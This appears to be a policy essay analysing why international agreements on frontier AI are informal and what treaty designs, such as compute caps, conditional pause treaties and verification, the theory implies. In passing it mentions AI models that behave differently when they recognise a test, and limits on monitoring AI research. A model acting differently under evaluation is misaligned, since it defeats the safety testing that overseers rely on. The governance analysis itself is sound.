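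China's behaviour also fits, though less clearly. Xi speaks of human control more readily than Trump does, but Chinese leaders have criticized deliberate restrictions on AI development. Easing the chip controls was one of Xi's main aims for the September summit. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it as a way to share AI with the developing world.

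The leading states' power explains less about the form of agreements they did not join. France and Canada could have signed a treaty with the other four countries in the Paris Call, since neither the United States nor China was there to stop them. These countries may have seen little point in binding only themselves. They may also have wanted to include the companies as partners, which normally can't be parties to a treaty alongside states.

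The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, when it already led the world in AI. Five months later, under a new president, it refused to sign the Paris statement. The balance of power had hardly changed, so domestic politics must explain at least part of the shift. Even the convention exempted defence and national security, the areas where the leading states most wanted freedom.

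### Can outside options explain the US–China agreements?

Verdier's theory predicts informal agreements where each state can replace a partner that cheats. That condition might hold for some cooperation on AI. For example, a government that wants to share methods for testing models can choose among several partners and drop one that contributes nothing.

The condition does not hold between the United States and China. No agreement with Britain or Japan would stop a Chinese company from building a dangerous model, and China's new organization gives China no influence over American laboratories. As with nuclear arms, Verdier's theory therefore predicts a treaty unless both countries are harmony types.

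The two governments may be harmony types on the matters they have agreed so far. A government loses almost nothing by exchanging views, and its generals have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. Reporting incidents, however, might force a government to reveal a security failure or the abilities of a secret system, which may be why the published accounts mention a channel but no duty to notify. If so, the agreements are informal because they require nothing that either side minds giving, and outside options do not explain their form.

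The channel could also work through reciprocity. If China failed to report an incident, the United States could stop reporting its own. Each superpower likewise kept to the SALT limits only as long as the other did. Reciprocity would require each government to find out about the other's unreported incidents, which is harder than counting missile silos.

Outside options are more useful for explaining why the United States resists a treaty. If Trump believes that the country can stay ahead by acting alone, he has little reason to accept legal limits. The power-based account predicts almost the same thing. The two accounts differ over what makes an informal promise hold. Nobody can observe that yet, because no public record shows either government using the incident channel or breaking a promise about AI.

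Verdier's claim about signals is equally hard to test. In 2019 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, whom Natorski quotes, hoped that international organizations would let states "signal sincere commitment" to developing AI for everyone's benefit. So far, states have given up too little by joining the declarations to signal such commitment.

### Three reasons, one result

The fact that AI agreements are informal is not enough to show why, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose three governments each compare a treaty with an informal agreement. The first two have partners they cannot replace, so the extra reliability of a treaty is worth 8 to each. The third can easily replace its partner, so that reliability is worth only 2 to it.

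- For the first government, a treaty costs 10 in time and later revisions, and 2 in lost freedom to act alone.
- For the second, these costs are 2 and 10.
- For the third, they are 3 and 3.

All three would lose 4 by choosing a treaty, so they choose an informal agreement. The table shows how changing one circumstance at a time would affect the net value of a treaty.

| Main reason for avoiding a treaty | As things stand | Treaties become easy to make and revise | Acting alone loses its value | The partner has no substitute |
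|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −4 | 6 | −2 | −4 |
| A free hand | −4 | −2 | 6 | −4 |
| Replaceable partners | −4 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Each change makes only one of the governments prefer a treaty. The last column already describes the United States and China, since neither has a substitute for the other, yet they have not made a treaty on AI. Replaceable partners therefore cannot be the main reason they lack one. The two governments could also have used a quick binding form for the incident channel, which is evidence against ratification as the reason in that case. They may still have wanted to be able to revise the arrangement as AI changes.

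The remaining explanations are hard to separate because the United States has a strong AI industry, a president hostile to regulation and a Senate that rarely approves treaties, each of which would lead it to avoid binding limits. It is also not publicly known whether China asked for a binding text in September, or whether either side considered one. If China asked and the United States refused, that would support the power-based account. If neither raised the question, the most likely explanation would be that both thought the promises too minor to need legal force.

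A proposal by UN Secretary-General António Guterres may soon provide a better test. On 23 November 2026 he called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If the main obstacle is the time and effort of negotiating and revising agreements, governments should accept real oversight that is quick to set up and easy to revise. If the leading states mainly want to avoid constraints, they should resist oversight even in a non-binding text. Trump's speech to the General Assembly two months earlier suggests that the United States would resist it.

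## How might agreements on frontier AI be structured if the theory is right?

In Verdier's model, which legal form can work depends on how much each government would gain by cheating, whether it could replace a partner that cheats, and whether any government is known to cooperate without being forced to. Verdier wrote about security agreements, not AI, so the predictions here are inferences from the model.

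An informal agreement on frontier AI is enough if no state is tempted to cheat, or if a state known to cooperate can walk away from partners that are only mildly tempted. Otherwise the model implies that a treaty is needed, though a state that is tempted strongly enough will not join one.

### Who has an alternative?

Without an agreement, the United States and China can each race alone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. As the gap narrows, China can demand better terms because its alternative to a deal improves.

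Racing is a good alternative to an agreement only for a government that thinks it can survive the result. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts see about a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. A president who believed this would accept a much less favourable deal than one who did not, but the other side cannot observe what the president believes.

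Other countries cannot stop the race, but they can choose their suppliers. They can pay for access to American models or download Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research group, said at an October event that Chinese developers can influence the world market without matching American ones everywhere. A downloaded model also keeps working if its supplier quarrels with the country using it. These countries therefore have good alternatives as customers.

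Companies can change where they sell more easily than where they train. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. Moving a large training operation requires electricity, a data centre and advanced chips, and the United States restricts exports of those chips. An American limit on training might drive some work abroad, but the chip controls would leave it fewer places to go. No one knows how many companies would try to move, because the United States has not imposed such a limit.

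### Four problems

The table applies the model to four possible subjects of agreement.

| Problem | Temptation to cheat | Other partners? | Known cooperator? | Form the model implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident reports | Low for visible incidents, higher for hidden ones | No | No | Informal for visible incidents, treaty for hidden ones |
| Shared safety testing | Low for methods, higher for access to secret models | Several | Possibly Britain | Informal for methods |
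| Limits on exports or access | High for a country that would lose sales | Few or none | The United States, on chips for China | Informal among suppliers with their own security reasons, otherwise a treaty |
| Cap or pause on training | High | No | No | Treaty with verification |

If an accident happens in a Chinese laboratory, American officials cannot get China's account of it from another country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggests that the two governments start with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussion of incidents that are already public. The model supports this approach, because reporting something the other side has already noticed gives little away and both governments may do it willingly. They have more to lose by reporting hidden failures, so a duty to report those would need a treaty and some way of detecting failures that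 go unreported. With or without a treaty, it would help to have a precise list of incidents to report, which could include any case of an AI system breaking into a foreign government's computers.

Verdier's mechanism fits safety testing best. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes how British and American government institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Japan, Singapore, Canada and France have similar institutes, so a government that learns nothing from one partner can turn to another. Britain may be close to a known cooperator because it tests models for its own purposes.

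The United States and China could also compare methods informally. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, proposes technical exchanges on loss of control over AI and on models that behave differently when they recognize a test. Neither country would have to accept binding limits first.

Testing is harder to share when testers need to examine a model's inner workings. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get that access only to models developed in its own country. Foreign governments would then have to rely on the institute's results, even though it might pass a risky model to help a domestic company. Those governments could later stop accepting its results, but the model might already be in use by then.

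Existing chip controls show that irreplaceable partners can cooperate informally. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, without publishing a text. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, so no other country could have taken the Netherlands' place. The three governments had security reasons of their own, which would make them harmony types. But the United States could also threaten to apply its export rules to foreign goods made with American technology, so American power may explain the agreement equally well.

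Limits on access to AI models are harder to sustain. If an American company refuses a customer, the customer may be able to download a Chinese model instead. An agreement among American allies would therefore do little about a danger that open-weight Chinese models also pose.

### Why a US–China limit is the hard case

Each superpower would benefit if the other stopped training more capable models while it continued. Neither can replace the other as a partner, and neither is known to hold back even when its rival doesn't. Under Verdier's model, an informal agreement between them to limit training should fail.

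A government might become known as a cooperator by restricting its own companies first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the United States could begin with domestic limits and later extend them abroad. They argue that the domestic limits would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. A week before they wrote, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked Washington to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development.

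There is some public demand for restraint. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. On Verdier's earlier reasoning about domestic politics, a limit that voters demanded would be evidence that the United States gains from restraint whatever China does. But his model also implies that a state invites exploitation if it is known to cooperate and has no other partner. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

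Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that does not depend on trust, with agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. The pact can work only if each government is confident that the other is also restrained. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, similarly argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more risks.

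Verdier assumes that breaches are detected, but extending the earlier worked example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that a state has a chance p of catching each breach and does nothing about breaches it misses. If it retaliates for one round, always cheating is worth 2 / (0.1 + 0.045p) to its partner. If it ends cooperation for good, always cheating is worth 2 / (0.1 + 0.45p). As before, the partner complies if 20 − 5b is at least as large as the value of always cheating, where b is what the partner loses by giving way.

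| Chance of catching a breach | Highest b that complies, one round of retaliation | Highest b that complies, cooperation ends for good |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.24 | 3.27 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 2.77 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 1.89 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A treaty that nobody can verify restrains only states that would have cooperated anyway. A severe penalty can make up for weak detection, since a 20 percent chance that cheating ends the agreement deters more states than certain but brief retaliation. But ending the agreement also hurts the honest state, so a state considering cheating may doubt that the honest state would carry out the threat.

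These figures are based on the assumption that states can always retaliate in a later round. A government that expected superintelligence to put it beyond anyone's reach would not fear retaliation, so other states would have to discover its secret project before it succeeded. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan leaves AI chips in existence, which could make a breakout quick. If states also dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

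### A treaty with the power to pause training

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let developers continue work only while their models passed safety audits. The treaty would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whether for civilian or military use. Government institutes would examine these models during development, and private auditors would check each developer's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make sure development paused.

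Computing power is a convenient first filter because more capable models tend to use more of it, and it depends on specialized chips that governments can track. The conditional treaty would stop only models that appeared dangerous, so it would require less of states than a general ban. Its supporters argue that without an international agreement, competition could lead governments to neglect safety.

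The main difficulty is deciding when a risk is unacceptable. Britain's institute has acknowledged that today's tests cannot certify that a system is safe. Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for, and slightly rewording a question can change the result. Many cases would be what Verdier calls unclear, and he argues that states need a third party to settle them. Yet under this proposal each country's institute would usually judge that country's own companies. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. The theory implies that this body should also review disputed decisions to continue training.

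### A cap on computing power

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The 10²⁴ cap is low by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations.

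Inspectors would begin by locating the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (powerful chips from 2022) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed for low-precision calculations would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The coalition would also track new chips and restrict supplies to non-member countries. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions or take stronger action to disrupt the project.

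The case for such a strict agreement is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human values or predict which training run will be too dangerous, so governments would have to stop well before the danger point. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough, because they expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years.

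The strongest objection is that improved methods would let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year, while Epoch AI's *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks* puts the factor at about six. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the cap in 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In an online forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's most capable models may have used more.

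Scher and colleagues would answer this objection by also banning research that leads towards superintelligence. They think intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers could verify the ban, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. But AI systems now do a growing share of it, and interviews with human researchers would reveal less if a small team could direct many AI agents.

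Finke recommends that such a cap last for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the limit. A state could leave early in extraordinary circumstances, for instance if a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. He suggests four months' notice because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. He assumes that members cannot shut down each other's chips, so their main reason to comply would be reputation. That makes his proposal closer to Lipson's theory than to Verdier's, in which reputation matters little.

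### A club that can withhold benefits

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organization certify whether countries enforce common AI standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues connect this design to evidence that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and could be enforced. The United States and Europe used the same kind of pressure in their "power play" at the WTO.

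In Verdier's model, a club is most effective when its members can exclude a cheating state that has no alternative to the club. China's AI models give excluded countries an alternative, so a club without China would have much less influence. A club that includes China could still collapse if Beijing and Washington each protected their own partners from exclusion.

Pressure might also bring China into an agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a limit on both countries. The threat resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power because it makes China's alternative to an agreement worse. It can work only if the United States also promises to lift the pressure once China complies. China has reason to doubt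 that promise as long as American officials describe keeping their lead as a goal in itself.

### Soft commitments first

Some researchers think a treaty on AI is not feasible for now. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued in 2024 that rivalry and slow ratification stood in the way, but that non-binding agreements and statements of principle could prepare for something stronger. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls on the two governments to begin by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. Scher and colleagues also favour proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, because arms control has often developed that way.

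Companies could take some of these steps themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies individually adopt "common limits", which they would not cross until they had reached set milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. One measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while making its models more capable.

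Outside checks would make such promises more believable. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about as much access as its own risk assessors have, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Governments could also use the measurements and experience from company pledges in a later treaty.

The danger is that soft commitments will never become binding. Few of the informal organizations that Vabulas and Snidal counted have adopted a treaty, although many probably never intended to. Verdier's model offers little guidance here because states in it cannot change an agreement's form later. If his argument about signals is right, opening a data centre to foreign inspectors would build more trust than another joint declaration.

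A framework convention is a binding version of the same approach, in which states ratify a treaty with general aims and add detailed protocols later. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend this for AI, with a list of protocols and deadlines agreed at the start. The process was slow for climate change. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but the first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005.

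### Is it too early for a treaty?

Verdier's argument about signals gives the United States a reason to prefer a treaty, because other governments may fear that it wants to win the race and then act alone. Most of the signal would come from what the treaty requires. A cap with inspections could reassure those governments in a way that a treaty of general principles could not, because a government that secretly meant to race would have to hide its work or abandon it.

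Easy withdrawal would weaken the signal. Finke's four-month notice period is shorter than those in most of the 86 agreements he uses for comparison. A short period makes joining safer for a cautious government, but a government that intends to race could also join and leave when it was ready. A longer period would be more reassuring, though it would leave members exposed if a country outside the agreement caught up.

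A treaty could also lock a bad rule in place. In 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If governments had written that number into a treaty, the treaty would now miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Governments could instead let a technical body revise the threshold, as in several proposals. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviews as often as every couple of months. But a legislature may not want to ratify a treaty whose central number can change so easily.

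In October 2026, James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data they would need to negotiate. He considers standards and guidelines more realistic.

Ratification is another obstacle, because a treaty that failed in the Senate could leave other governments less sure of American intentions. The five-year SALT I Interim Agreement was binding but avoided the Senate's two-thirds requirement by going to both houses of Congress. A limit on AI training could take the same form, with a date on which the parties would have to renew or replace it. That would make approval easier and limit how long a bad threshold stayed in force, but it would not settle how to verify the limit.
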